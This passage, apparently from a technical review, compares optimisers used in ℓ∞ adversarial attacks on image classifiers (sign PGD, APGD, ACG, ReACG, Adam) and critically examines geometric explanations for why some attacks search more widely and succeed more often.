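$$\text{unclipped raw gradient:} \quad h^{(k+1)} = h^{(k)} + \eta\, g(\text{clip}(h^{(k)})), \quad \delta^{(k+1)} = \text{clip}(h^{(k+1)})$$

In the third rule, *h* is a hidden variable that may exceed the limits. The attack clips a copy of *h* whenever it needs an image, but continues the search from the unclipped values.

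Suppose the raw steps at one pixel value are +0.6, +0.9 and −0.3, in units of ε. The clipped rule moves the pixel value to 0.6, then to 1 (cutting off the excess 0.5), then back to 0.7. The unclipped rule keeps the excess in *h*, which goes to 0.6, 1.5 and then 1.2. The third step is too small to cancel the excess, so the pixel value stays at its upper limit.

If the step size is constant and *h* starts at zero, *h* is the step size times the sum of all gradients so far. Old gradients keep their full weight, as they do in momentum FGSM with a decay factor of 1. The unclipped rule should therefore flip few pixel values late in a run.

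Yang and colleagues tuned the step size separately for each attack, then ran each attack for seven steps on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with ε = 8/255. The table gives the average movement as a percentage of the box's width, 2ε.

| Measurement | Sign PGD | Clipped raw gradient | Unclipped raw gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values at ±ε after step 1 | 31.7% | 24.2% | 34.5% |
| Pixel values at ±ε after step 7 | 86.9% | 59.1% | 70.6% |
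| Average movement in step 1 | 27% | 18% | 23% |
| Average movement in step 7 | 5% | 8% | 3% |
| Robust accuracy after step 1 | 65.51% | 58.74% | 55.65% |
| Robust accuracy after step 7 | 43.19% | 44.54% | 42.88% |

The unclipped rule moved the image least from the third step on, as its formula suggests, and yet it broke the most images. (An average movement of 3% could mean that 3% of the pixel values crossed the whole box or that many more moved slightly, so it doesn't tell us how many changed.)

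In Yang and colleagues' measurements, sign PGD moved farther than the clipped raw gradient only in the first three steps. It overtook the clipped rule in success at the fourth step, when the clipped rule was already moving farther. These measurements contradict their explanation that sign PGD's advantage comes from larger changes in the later steps.

The share of pixel values at the boundary doesn't predict success either, since the strongest of the three attacks had the middle share. It also doesn't measure diversity, because an attack that stays in one corner and an attack that jumps to a random corner at each step both have every pixel value at the boundary.

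Yang and colleagues also offer a theorem in support of larger moves. It concerns a network with one hidden layer, weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>, and a squared-error loss *L*. If *L* and *L*′ are the losses before and after a step from δ to δ′, then

$$L' - L \le \tfrac{\sqrt{2}}{2}\,|w_1^{\top}|\,|w_2|\,|\delta' - \delta|\left(\sqrt{L'} + \sqrt{L}\right)$$

Dividing both sides by the sum of the square roots makes the meaning clearer:

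$$\sqrt{L'} - \sqrt{L} \le \tfrac{\sqrt{2}}{2}\,|w_1^{\top}|\,|w_2|\,|\delta' - \delta|$$

This is an upper bound on the gain, so a very short move cannot produce a large gain, but a long move can gain nothing or lower the loss. In the earlier two-pixel example, ACG made the longest possible move in the box when it jumped from the best corner to the worst.

The unclipped rule has a small advantage, mainly in the early steps. Seven steps of it left lower robust accuracy than sign PGD in 17 of 19 combinations of model and budget, by 0.03 to 1.15 percentage points, and tied in the other two. The gap shrank with more steps. When Yang and colleagues replaced the first two of APGD's 100 steps with unclipped raw-gradient steps, the new version led on 11 models by 0.60 to 3.03 points after those two steps, but by at most 0.33 points at the end of the run.

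### AdaGrad and Adam

AdaGrad and Adam are optimisers for training networks that give each variable its own step size. In an attack, the variables are the pixel values. AdaGrad updates them by

$$x_i^{(k+1)} = P_S\left(x_i^{(k)} + \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{k}} \cdot \frac{g_i^{(k)}}{\sqrt{v_i^{(k)}}}\right)$$

where *v*<sub>i</sub> is the average of the squared gradients at that pixel value so far. In practice a small constant keeps the denominator away from zero. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, point out that sign PGD is a special case of this scaling. If *v*<sub>i</sub> contains only the current squared gradient, the fraction becomes *g*<sub>i</sub>/|*g*<sub>i</sub>|, which is the sign.

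Adam also replaces the gradient in the numerator with a moving average:

$$m_i^{(k)} = \rho_1 m_i^{(k-1)} + (1-\rho_1)\, g_i^{(k)}, \qquad v_i^{(k)} = \rho_2 v_i^{(k-1)} + (1-\rho_2)\,(g_i^{(k)})^2$$

The step is η*m*<sub>i</sub>/√*v*<sub>i</sub>, after a correction for starting both averages at zero. With that correction, Adam's first step is a sign step.

Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is 1, 1 and −0.2 at the first three steps. The table shows the third step under each rule before projection, with ρ<sub>1</sub> = 0.9 and ρ<sub>2</sub> = 0.99 for Adam.

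| Rule | Third step, as a multiple of η |
|---|---|
| Sign step | −1 |
| Raw gradient | −0.2 |
| AdaGrad | −0.14 |
| Adam | +0.68 |

The sign step reverses at full length, AdaGrad reverses weakly, and Adam is still moving up. At equal step sizes, AdaGrad and Adam should therefore move fewer pixel values across the box than sign PGD, and their search points should lie closer together. A larger η could cancel this difference, because even AdaGrad's step of −0.14η would cross the whole box if η were large enough.

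*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) gives the most detailed comparison of Adam with sign steps. It runs eight attacks, which differ mainly in their loss functions, for 100 iterations each on three CIFAR-10 models and three ImageNet models. Adam made the attack weaker in all 48 combinations of model and attack, leaving robust accuracy 0.64 to 6.47 points higher than sign steps did. With cross-entropy, for example, robust accuracy on the first CIFAR-10 model was 72.26% with Adam and 70.65% with sign steps. The paper concludes that Adam "does not significantly enhance" the attack, which understates this result.

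But Adam may not be the cause. The supplement to *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* explains that the Adam version also changed the variables of the search. It set each pixel's change to ε·tanh(*w*<sub>i</sub>) and optimised *w*<sub>i</sub>, starting with a learning rate of 0.05. The tanh function flattens out near −1 and 1, so a pixel value approaches its limit without reaching it. With steps of at most 0.05 in *w*<sub>i</sub>, it takes about 30 iterations to move a pixel value from the centre to 90% of its limit, and another 59 to reach the same point on the other side. A run of 100 iterations therefore leaves time for hardly any crossings.

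Other evidence casts doubt on the change of variables. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) splits known attacks into interchangeable parts and builds 576 attacks from them, using four optimisers including Adam. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the ℓ∞ attacks that used a tanh change of variables did worse than those that didn't. The paper's change of variables keeps pixel values within the valid brightness range rather than within ε of the original, so the comparison is only suggestive.

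Two papers from 2019 favour Adam. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* reports that Adam consistently gave a stronger attack than updates using the gradient's sign. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* found Adam the most consistent optimiser and the least sensitive to step size. Both papers started with a step size of 0.1 and cut it tenfold twice during the run, though the first used a constant 0.1 for one of its attacks.

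If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of 0.1 is wider than the whole box at ε = 8/255, so Adam's first step moves every pixel value with a non-zero gradient to a limit. In the tanh version, the first step covers only 5% of the distance from the centre to a limit. The conflicting conclusions may therefore be due more to the step sizes and the change of variables than to Adam itself. A fair test would run Adam directly on the pixel values, with APGD's step-size schedule and the same loss.

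### Random and decaying steps

A random step length changes where a pixel value stops, but not the direction in which it moves. In the earlier two-pixel example where PGD alternated forever between the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1), the adversarial examples along the right-hand edge had a second coordinate between 0 and 0.5. From (1, 1), a step length drawn uniformly from 0 to 2ε would land there one time in four. Randomness can therefore break a cycle, but if the gradient signs never change, it only varies the route to the same corner.

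Decaying steps reduce movement more predictably. APGD halves one step size for the whole image, while Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, give every pixel value its own step size, which can never grow. They start from momentum FGSM, whose sign step is the running sum *m*<sub>i</sub> multiplied by η/|*m*<sub>i</sub>|. This multiplier rises whenever |*m*<sub>i</sub>| falls. Their rule replaces 1/|*m*<sub>i</sub>| with

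$$d_i^{(k)} = \min\left(\frac{1}{|m_i^{(k+1)}|},\; d_i^{(k-1)}\right)$$

Suppose that the running sum at one pixel value is 0.0010, then 0.0004, then −0.0002, and that the overall step size η is constant. Momentum FGSM moves the pixel value by η, η and −η. If *d* is 1,000 after the first step, the new rule moves it by η, 0.4η and −0.2η. Late reversals shrink, so the search settles. (The printed pseudocode starts every *d* at 1, already far below 1/|*m*<sub>i</sub>| for any realistic image. Taken literally, the limit would never change and the attack would take raw momentum steps.)

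The evidence for this rule concerns transfer, which means making adversarial examples on one model and testing them on another. In an experiment that motivated the rule, examples were made with iterative FGSM on one ImageNet model and tested on a second. Their success rate fell from 37.1% with two iterations to 15.5% with 20. Tao, Dai and colleagues attribute the fall to step sizes that don't decay. However, a longer search may fit the first model's peculiarities more closely, in which case transfer would fall even as the loss on the first model rose.

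An update rule that is less successful on the model under attack can produce examples that transfer better to other models. In Yang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet with ε = 8/255, sign PGD fooled the source model on 99.97% of images, and the unclipped raw gradient fooled it on 99.30%. On a second network, DenseNet-121, sign PGD's examples succeeded 54.52% of the time, while the unclipped rule's examples succeeded 59.42% of the time.

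Tao, Long and colleagues also judged their adaptive attack, AdaMI, by transfer. AdaMI adds momentum to the update and scales it by the past momentum instead of the past gradients. Both groups prove that their methods converge when the loss is concave. A concave loss has no separate peaks to explore, so these proofs don't establish whether the search would find different adversarial examples on a real network.

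### Curvature

Second-order attacks model how the gradient will change as the image moves. A trust-region method looks for the best step *p* within a distance *r* of the current point:

$$\max_p \; g^{\top}p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p^{\top}Hp \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert p \rVert \le r$$

*H* is the matrix of second derivatives. After each step, the method compares the actual gain with the predicted gain and enlarges or shrinks *r* accordingly. If *H* is zero and distance is measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the solution is *r* · sign(*g*), so a sign step is a trust-region step without the curvature term.

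The quadratic model is exact on the two-pixel loss that made PGD cycle endlessly. From the centre, a single trust-region step with *r* = ε, constrained to the box, reaches (1, 0.25), which is an adversarial example and the point of highest loss in the box. APGD needed three iterations to find an adversarial example on this loss. Using the curvature strengthens the attack here by stopping the second pixel value from oscillating, which also reduces the spread of the search.

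On real networks, exact second derivatives may add little. Many networks use ReLU, a function made of two straight pieces, which makes their class scores piecewise linear in the image. The CW loss is a difference between two scores, so on such a network *H* is zero wherever it exists, and the trust-region step is again a sign step. Cross-entropy has curvature, but *H* has about 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR image, so a practical attack has to approximate it. ACG instead compares gradients at two points that may be far apart, so it can respond to a change from one linear piece to another.

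Tao and colleagues (2025) describe AdaGrad as a second-order technique that approximates *H* with a diagonal matrix. This is only loosely true, because squared gradients measure steepness rather than curvature. On a sloping linear loss, *H* is zero but AdaGrad's *v*<sub>i</sub> isn't.

### Rankings of complete attacks

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison of attacks. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine models, and allowed each run at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network, enough for about 1,000 ordinary steps. It scored how close each attack came to the best known results and recorded success rates and run times, but did not measure the spread of the search.

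For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, a version of APGD that targets several classes in turn scored 97.6%, ordinary APGD 97.5%, and the basic iterative method 94.6%. On ImageNet, the basic iterative method scored 98% and ordinary APGD 97%. With this many steps, simply repeating a sign step performs close to the best attacks, and the choice of optimiser matters less than a comparison over seven steps might suggest.

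For every distance, nearly all the top attacks normalise the gradient or otherwise stop its size from determining the step size. The first-place attacks all shrink their steps during the run, and only a few of the best use Adam or momentum. These are only correlations, because the attacks differ in many other ways. Cinà and colleagues also ran every implementation with its default settings, which favours normalised gradients because no single default step size for raw gradients could suit every model. Yang and colleagues had to search step sizes from 1 to more than 30,000 to make raw gradients work.

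Differences between implementations can be much larger than those between update rules. In 2025, Cinà and colleagues highlighted a gap between two versions of APGD under the ℓ1 distance, which adds up all the changes to an image. For the box, the two versions scored 97.5% and 77.5% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, however, APGD scored 97% in one library and 39.1% in its original code. The library used the DLR loss by default and the original code used cross-entropy, so the update rule may not explain any of the gap.

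The supplement that compared Adam with sign steps also compares ACG with its competitor A³ on seven CIFAR-10 models. ACG left lower robust accuracy than A³ on six of them, which reverses the ranking in *SoK*. But two of the models have the same results as each other for both attacks, to the last digit, so at least one row is probably a copying error. PMA, an attack that takes sign steps without conjugate gradients and maximises a new loss, left robust accuracy 0.91 to 3.44 points lower than ACG did on all seven models. That difference is larger than the typical gap between ACG and APGD.

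## What geometric explanations have been offered, and how well do they hold?

ACG moves farther than APGD and changes its target class more often. Researchers have explained both differences by the shape of the loss within the feasible region, but most of the experiments recorded only the attacks' search paths. Losses with quite different shapes can produce the same path, so an explanation can fit the results even if no one has tested it.

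### Stretched hills

Yamamura and colleagues motivated ACG with ill-conditioning, where the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others and steepest ascent zigzags. If APGD zigzagged like this, many gradient signs would flip at every iteration. That could explain its low DI, because points that alternate between two places form two clusters. But this explanation fits poorly with the measured movement. A pixel value that swings back and forth moves by most of its step, whereas APGD moved less than ACG and lost more of its movement to projection.

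The sign step also discards much of the correction, as the earlier quadratic example showed. The best evidence on this explanation is a test that Yamamura and colleagues ran for another reason. They replaced negative values of β with zero in ACG, as many conjugate-gradient methods do. The table gives success rates with five restarts and the CW loss.

| CIFAR-10 model | APGD | ACG with negative β set to 0 | ACG |
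|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues (the outlier) | 49.67% | 50.68% | 55.77% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 39.59% | 39.51% | 40.03% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 42.91% | 42.88% | 43.15% |

The change affected 30% to 41% of iterations. It removed ACG's entire lead on two models and 5.09 points of its 6.10-point lead on the outlier. It also lowered ACG's DI.

On a quadratic hill with exact line searches, β is the ratio of two squared gradient lengths, so it is never negative. The classical cure for zigzagging would therefore have survived this change intact. ACG's lead depends on negative values of β, which the classical method never produces on such a hill, so it probably doesn't come from correcting zigzags. (This reasoning assumes that the code used the 2022 formula. The 2024 paper prints β with the opposite sign.)

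### A peak outside the box

Yamamura and colleagues explain APGD's short moves differently. They observe that APGD's search points lie close to the edge of the box and that its steps point outwards. They argue that PGD-type attacks tend to keep moving towards the same local optimum, and that if this optimum lies outside the box, projection returns the point to nearly where it was.

Their evidence is the ratio of cancelled movement to actual movement:

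$$\frac{\lVert z^{(k+1)} - z'^{(k+1)} \rVert_2}{\lVert x^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)} \rVert_2}$$

Here *z*′ is the point before projection and *z* is the point after it. This version follows the paper's text. The printed formula has a different denominator, which contains an undefined point *x*′, and the figure caption inverts the ratio. Only the version above fits the conclusion that a higher ratio means more wasted movement.

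Even an attack that chose each corner at random, with steps of 2ε, would have a ratio of about 1, so only the difference between attacks is informative. APGD's higher ratio shows that it pushes outwards, but not that the loss peaks outside the box. If the loss rose steadily in one direction, it would have no peak, yet PGD would still run to a corner and have every later step cancelled. Enlarging the box and checking whether the attack stops before the new edge could distinguish the two cases. Yamamura and colleagues don't report such a test.

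There is some direct evidence for the steady slope. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* computed the gradient of each class score at a hundred random points in the box around each of ten test images. In an exactly linear model, all the gradients of one score would be identical. For adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, the gradients lay mostly along a few directions, and the paper concludes that these models are almost linear near the images. An adversarially trained MNIST model was much less linear. Random points may not represent the corners that attacks visit, but the result makes stable gradient signs likely on the kind of model that Yamamura and colleagues attacked. If the signs are stable, there is no need to assume a peak outside the box.

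### Many separate peaks

If the loss has many peaks, a search that stays near the first one may miss a higher one elsewhere. Yamamura and colleagues illustrate this with a function of two variables:

$$f(x,y) = -10\exp\left(-0.2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(x^4+y^2)}\right) + \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(\cos 2\pi x + \cos 2\pi y)\right)$$

The cosines add regular ripples, and the plotted region contains six local optima. One search in the figure converges on the optimum nearest its start, another keeps moving without converging, and a third moves widely at first and then converges on the best optimum. The figure illustrates the intended behaviour of ACG, but it is not evidence that ACG behaves this way or that a network's loss looks like this function.

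Real networks seem to have many peaks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, using both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The final points were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the changes to the image were nearly at right angles to one another. Yet the final losses for each image were very similar, with no extreme outliers.

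Some of the distance between final points could come from pixel values with a zero gradient, which stay where the random start put them, so distance alone doesn't prove that the points lie on separate peaks. The most direct evidence available comes from Mądry and colleagues, who measured the loss along the straight line between pairs of final points. The loss was highest at the two ends and dipped in the middle, although it stayed well above the loss at a random point. A single smooth slope wouldn't produce such a dip, but a curved path of high loss might still connect the two points, so the test doesn't fully establish separate peaks.

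Similar peak heights limit what a wider search can gain, because reaching a different peak changes the outcome only for images with some peaks above the misclassification threshold and others below it. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks than PGD does. ACG's typical lead of about half a percentage point over APGD is consistent with this conjecture. Its six-point lead on the outlier model is harder to reconcile with it, though Mądry and colleagues used cross-entropy and didn't test that model.

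The different endpoints in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* are weaker evidence of many peaks, even though its text reports 1,000 random seeds per image (the figure captions also mention 100). Each run stops raising pixel values as soon as the model misclassifies the image, then reduces each changed value as far as it can while keeping the image misclassified. It therefore ends near the border between two classes and need not reach a peak.

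Such a method is likely to reach different endpoints even if the objective has only one peak. Suppose that an image has two pixel values, which can rise by *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub>, each from 0 to 1. The objective is *u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub> − 0.1(*u*<sub>1</sub>² + *u*<sub>2</sub>²), and the model misclassifies the image when *u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub> exceeds 1. The only peak in the box is at (1, 1). But one run may stop just past (0.5, 0.5), where the objective is 0.95, and another just past (0.9, 0.1), where it is 0.92. Neither run can reduce a pixel value much further before the model classifies the image correctly again. So even the range of objective values across seeds, which the paper also reports, doesn't establish that there are several peaks.

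### Many directions on one slope

Older work on "adversarial subspaces" explains how successful changes can differ greatly without belonging to separate peaks. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues looked for changes to an image that each cause an error and are at right angles to one another. They treated the loss as linear and required each change to have an ℓ2 (straight-line) length of at most ε.

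Suppose that the loss has to rise by γ before the model errs. A full-length step along the gradient *g* raises it by ε‖*g*‖. The largest possible number of successful changes at right angles is then

$$k = \left\lfloor \left(\frac{\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert}{\gamma}\right)^2 \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down, and *k* can't exceed the number of pixel values. If the step along the gradient is five times as strong as it needs to be, there is room for 25 such changes. (The paper prints the ratio upside down where it applies its lemma, but the lemma itself leads to this formula.)

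On fully connected MNIST networks, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 orthogonal adversarial directions per image, of which 24.87 also fooled a second network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the original network 99% of the time. On convolutional networks, the averages fell to 15.18 and 2.24.

All of these directions partly follow the same gradient. If the loss is linear, points between two of them raise it as much as the two ends do, so there is no dip and no second peak. The dip that Mądry and colleagues found between final points is therefore better evidence of separate peaks than the right angles they measured.

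*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) extended the construction to the ℓ∞ box, using tables of +1s and −1s whose rows are perpendicular. A corner that matches the gradient's signs at 60% of the pixel values has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the corner that FGSM reaches. At most 25 such corners can be perpendicular to one another. An attack could therefore find many very different adversarial examples from a single gradient where FGSM succeeds by a wide margin, but may have almost no choice where FGSM barely succeeds.

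The theory applies only when the loss is roughly linear. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) argues that an attacker restricted to a subspace, meaning all combinations of a few fixed directions, can hope to succeed only if the subspace has a non-negligible inner product with the gradient. However, Mądry and colleagues found successful changes that had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image and so, to first order, should have lowered the loss. Their success shows that the loss's curvature matters, and that a description based on one gradient misses some adversarial examples.

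### Several classes within reach

Separate peaks can arise even in a linear model, because the CW loss follows whichever wrong class currently leads. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* illustrates this with one pixel value and three classes. Here is a version with numbers. Let *u* be the change to the pixel value in units of ε, and suppose that the score differences from the correct class are

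$$\text{dog: } 0.5u - 0.7, \qquad \text{frog: } -1.5u - 1$$

At the original image, *u* = 0, dog is the leading wrong class and the loss is −0.7. PGD follows the gradient to *u* = 1, where the loss is −0.2 and the attack fails. An attack towards frog would have succeeded at *u* = −1, where the loss is 0.5, but PGD goes there only if it starts below *u* = −0.15. Dog is a decoy, a class that leads at first but can't be reached.

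The same paper used a million random linear classifiers to test how often this happens. With three classes and two random starts, PGD broke 96.16% of the inputs that could be broken. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, but its success rate fell to 92.39% when only one was. The experiment confirms that decoy classes can defeat a gradient attack, at least on random linear models.

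This explanation fits the ACG results well. For nearly all the images that only ACG attacked successfully, ACG and APGD ended with different target classes, as expected if APGD had followed a decoy. Yamamura and colleagues proposed in 2024 that longer moves make a change of target class more likely. They redesigned ACG to move farther and found that the new version also approached more classes. But the redesign also changed the search direction and the step-size schedule, so move length may not be the cause.

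The 2022 results don't clearly show that ACG's lead over APGD grows with the number of classes, as one might expect if more classes mean more borders near each image. ACG's median lead, calculated from the published success rates, was 0.44 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.41 on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes but the same image size and budget. The median lead was 0.74 points on ImageNet, but that comparison includes only five models, and the image size and budget also differ. The number of wrong classes close to an image may matter more than the total number of classes, but nobody has compared that number with ACG's lead.

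### When the attack has one best answer

In some models, an attack can end up in only a few places. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studies small networks that have to represent more classes than they have internal dimensions. The directions for different classes then overlap, which is called superposition, and an attack can exploit the overlap.

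Their toy networks are linear. A matrix *W*<sub>e</sub> compresses the input, and each class *c* has a vector *w*<sub>c</sub> that computes its score from the result. Under a limit on the ℓ2 length, the change that most favours class *k* over class *j* is

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

Stevinson and colleagues compared this optimum with the changes that ℓ2 PGD found using 50 steps and five restarts. The cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0 for random directions.

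These high similarities show that gradient attacks can reliably converge on a predictable answer, but the setting makes this easy. The difference between two class scores is linear, so it has exactly one maximum on a ball, which any competent optimiser should find. Each target class still has its own best perturbation, so different targets would give different adversarial examples.

Stevinson and colleagues also tested vision transformers, a type of image classifier. They used the overlap between class vectors to predict how an attack would shift the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual shifts was 0.89 when the network had only two dimensions to represent the ten classes, and 0.16 when it had ten. These results describe the structure of successful adversarial changes, but they don't show whether different runs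 or optimisers reach the same change.

### Small bends and large jumps

The near-linearity of robust models explains why APGD stays at the first corner it reaches, but it seems to make ACG's behaviour harder to understand. ACG can leave the first corner only if the gradient changes, and on an exactly linear model the gradient changes only if the leading class does. On such a model, ACG would switch classes in hardly more images than APGD does, but in practice it switched far more often. Decoy classes therefore can't explain ACG's switching unless the loss is also curved.

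A very slight bend is enough, as the formula for β shows. Let *g*<sup>(0)</sup> be the gradient at the start, *g*<sup>(1)</sup> the gradient after the first step, and *y* = *g*<sup>(0)</sup> − *g*<sup>(1)</sup>. ACG's first direction is *g*<sup>(0)</sup>, and substituting this into the update rule gives the second direction:

$$s^{(1)} = -y + \frac{\lVert y \rVert_2^2}{\langle g^{(0)}, y \rangle}\, g^{(0)}$$

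Making *y* a thousand times smaller shrinks the whole right-hand side by the same factor without changing its signs. ACG uses only the signs, so its second step depends on how the gradient changed relative to the gradient's starting direction, but not on the size of the change.

Take two pixel values and two wrong classes, with these score differences from the correct class:

$$\text{dog: } u_1 + 0.5u_2 + 0.005(u_1^2 - u_2^2) - 2, \qquad \text{frog: } -1.5(u_1 + u_2) - 2.2$$

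At the centre, dog is the top-scoring class and the gradient is (1, 0.5). PGD, APGD and ACG all move first to the corner (1, 1), where dog still scores highest, the loss is −0.5, and the gradient is (1.01, 0.49). PGD and APGD stay there because the signs of the gradient haven't changed. ACG computes *y* = (−0.01, 0.01) and β = −1.04, so its next direction is (−0.03, −0.03). It crosses the box to (−1, −1), where frog scores highest, the loss is 0.8, and the attack succeeds.

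If the bend were reversed, so that the first gradient entry shrank slightly and the second grew, ACG would stay at (1, 1) and fail, so the jump succeeds partly by luck. The jump also requires a negative β, which would explain why ACG lost most or all of its lead when Yamamura and colleagues set negative β values to zero.

This mechanism would explain both APGD's bunched points and ACG's long moves on the same nearly linear model, without assuming a peak outside the box. But it follows from the formula, and no experiment has tested it. The published plot of |β| can't confirm it because the plot omits the sign. Recording β with its sign at the second step, along with the angle between the first two gradients, would show how often ACG jumps for this reason.

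## Is it the diversity that makes the attack stronger?

ACG searches more widely than APGD and found adversarial examples for slightly more images on 63 of 64 models, but the wider search may not be the reason. In the slides for their 2022 talk, Yamamura and colleagues wrote only that "we believe" the diversified search contributes to the higher success rate, and they attributed most of the benefit to the early iterations. Better evidence comes from experiments in which they changed one part of the attack and checked whether it still outperformed APGD.

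### Switching directions partway through

In one of these experiments, Yamamura and colleagues built hybrid attacks that switch between conjugate-gradient and gradient directions when the step size falls. They ran the hybrids on the CIFAR-10 model by Ding and colleagues, where ACG has by far its largest lead.

| When the attack uses conjugate-gradient directions | Success rate | Lead over APGD |
|---|---|---|
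| Never (APGD) | 49.67% | |
| Only after the step size has fallen below 2ε | 50.85% | 1.18 points |
| Only while the step size is 2ε | 55.77% | 6.10 points |
| Until a switch at a step size of ε/2 | 55.84% | 6.17 points |
| Throughout (ACG) | 55.77% | 6.10 points |

On this model, the whole lead comes from using conjugate-gradient directions while the step size is 2ε. Keeping them for the rest of the run adds nothing, and the 0.07-point difference between the last two rows is only seven images in 10,000. Conjugate-gradient directions that start late help a little, but they seem to fool the model on images where the early ones would have fooled it anyway.

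The result is consistent with ACG exploring first and then refining what it has found. However, it shows only when the gain arises, not which property of the early directions causes it. Only early steps are large enough to cross the whole box, so any improvement in the choice of direction would have most of its effect early on. A hypothetical attack that went straight to the best corner without exploring would produce the same pattern in this table.

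The experiment also covers only one model. On a typical model, ACG's lead is about half a point, and nobody has reported whether that lead arises in the early phase too.

### Removing negative β

The version of ACG that replaces negative values of β with zero lost most of ACG's lead on the outlier and all of it on two other models, and it also had a lower DI. (The text of the 2022 paper puts this version level with APGD or below it, but the paper's own figures put it 1.01 points above APGD on the outlier.)

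DI and attack success both fell, as we would expect if diversity causes success. But setting β to zero also replaces the search direction with the plain gradient, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the attack did worse because its search was narrower or because its directions were worse.

Unlike APGD, ACG doesn't average its positions, but this difference alone probably doesn't explain ACG's lead. The version of ACG without negative β doesn't average either, yet it did no better than APGD on two of the three models. The lack of averaging may still explain part of the difference in DI.

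### The model on which ACG lost

ACG was the weaker attack on the CIFAR-100 model by Addepalli and colleagues, where its DI was unusually low, meaning it searched less widely than usual. Yamamura and colleagues suggest that this model needs an intensified search, which would make it a case where diversity hurts. The low DI fits the claim that diversity helps better than it fits their explanation, but the gap between the attacks is too small, and depends too much on the loss function, to be strong evidence.

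### How ReACG changes the search

In 2024, Yamamura and colleagues hypothesised that longer moves between search points lead the attack towards a greater number of wrong classes, and that this output diversity makes the attack more successful. They tested the idea with Rescaling-ACG (ReACG), which changes both β and the step-size schedule.

The change to β is meant to stop ACG from repeating its previous direction. At pixel value *i*, the old direction can outweigh the gradient only if |β| is greater than |*g*<sub>i</sub>/*s*<sub>i</sub>|. ReACG averages these ratios over all *n* pixel values and steps in when |β| exceeds the average:

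$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{g_i^{(k)}}{s_i^{(k-1)}}\right| < |\beta^{(k)}|$$

It then computes a second coefficient from gradients scaled to length 1. With the sign convention of 2022, this is

$$\tilde g^{(k)} = \frac{g^{(k)}}{\lVert g^{(k)} \rVert_2}, \qquad \tilde y^{(k-1)} = \tilde g^{(k-1)} - \tilde g^{(k)}, \qquad \tilde\beta^{(k)} = \frac{\langle -\tilde g^{(k)}, \tilde y^{(k-1)} \rangle}{\langle s^{(k-1)}, \tilde y^{(k-1)} \rangle}$$

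If the new coefficient has the smaller absolute value, ReACG uses it in place of β. The rest of the update is the same as ACG's, including the unscaled gradient in the formula for *s*.

With the formula as printed, ReACG's steps depend on the scale of the model's class scores, unless it uses a loss such as DLR that is unaffected by that scale. If two successive gradients both have length *G*, the new coefficient is β/*G*. Multiplying all the class scores by ten makes the gradients of the CW loss ten times longer, so the old direction counts for a tenth as much relative to the gradient. APGD and ACG move in the same way whatever the scale of the scores.

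A smaller β doesn't always mean a longer move. In the earlier two-pixel example where ACG jumped from the best corner to the worst, the gradient was (1, 1) at the centre and (2, 0.1) at the corner (1, 1). The average ratio is 1.05 and |β| is 19.1, so ReACG rescales β. The resulting move depends on the sign convention, because the 2024 paper has an extra minus sign in both formulas for β.

| Formula | ACG's β | ACG moves from (1, 1) to | ReACG's β | ReACG moves from (1, 1) to |
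|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 sign | −19.1 | (−1, −1) | 0.71 | stays at (1, 1) |
| 2024 sign, as printed | 19.1 | stays at (1, 1) | −0.71 | (1, −1) |

Rescaling cancels the longest move in the box with the 2022 sign, but lets a stuck search move again with the 2024 sign. Limiting β can therefore lengthen or shorten a move, depending on the sign.

On real images, lengthening seems to be the stronger effect. When Yamamura and colleagues added only the rescaling to ACG, the average |β| fell and the search points moved farther at each iteration.

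### Later checkpoints

ReACG also waits longer before it halves the step size. It uses APGD's formula for the checkpoints with three different constants. The first interval takes up 43% of the run instead of 22%, each later interval is 24 percentage points shorter than the one before instead of three, and the minimum length is 8% instead of 6%. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 43, 62, 70, 78, 86 and 94. The step size stays at 2ε for at least 43 iterations, and six halvings can reduce it only to ε/32, compared with ε/128 under APGD's schedule.

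Yamamura and colleagues found these constants with Optuna, a program that searches for good parameter settings. They ran 100 trials on each of five CIFAR-10 models, searching for settings that gave low robust accuracy and a high average CW loss. None of the five is among the 30 models on which they later tested ReACG, so the tuning didn't directly favour ReACG in those tests.

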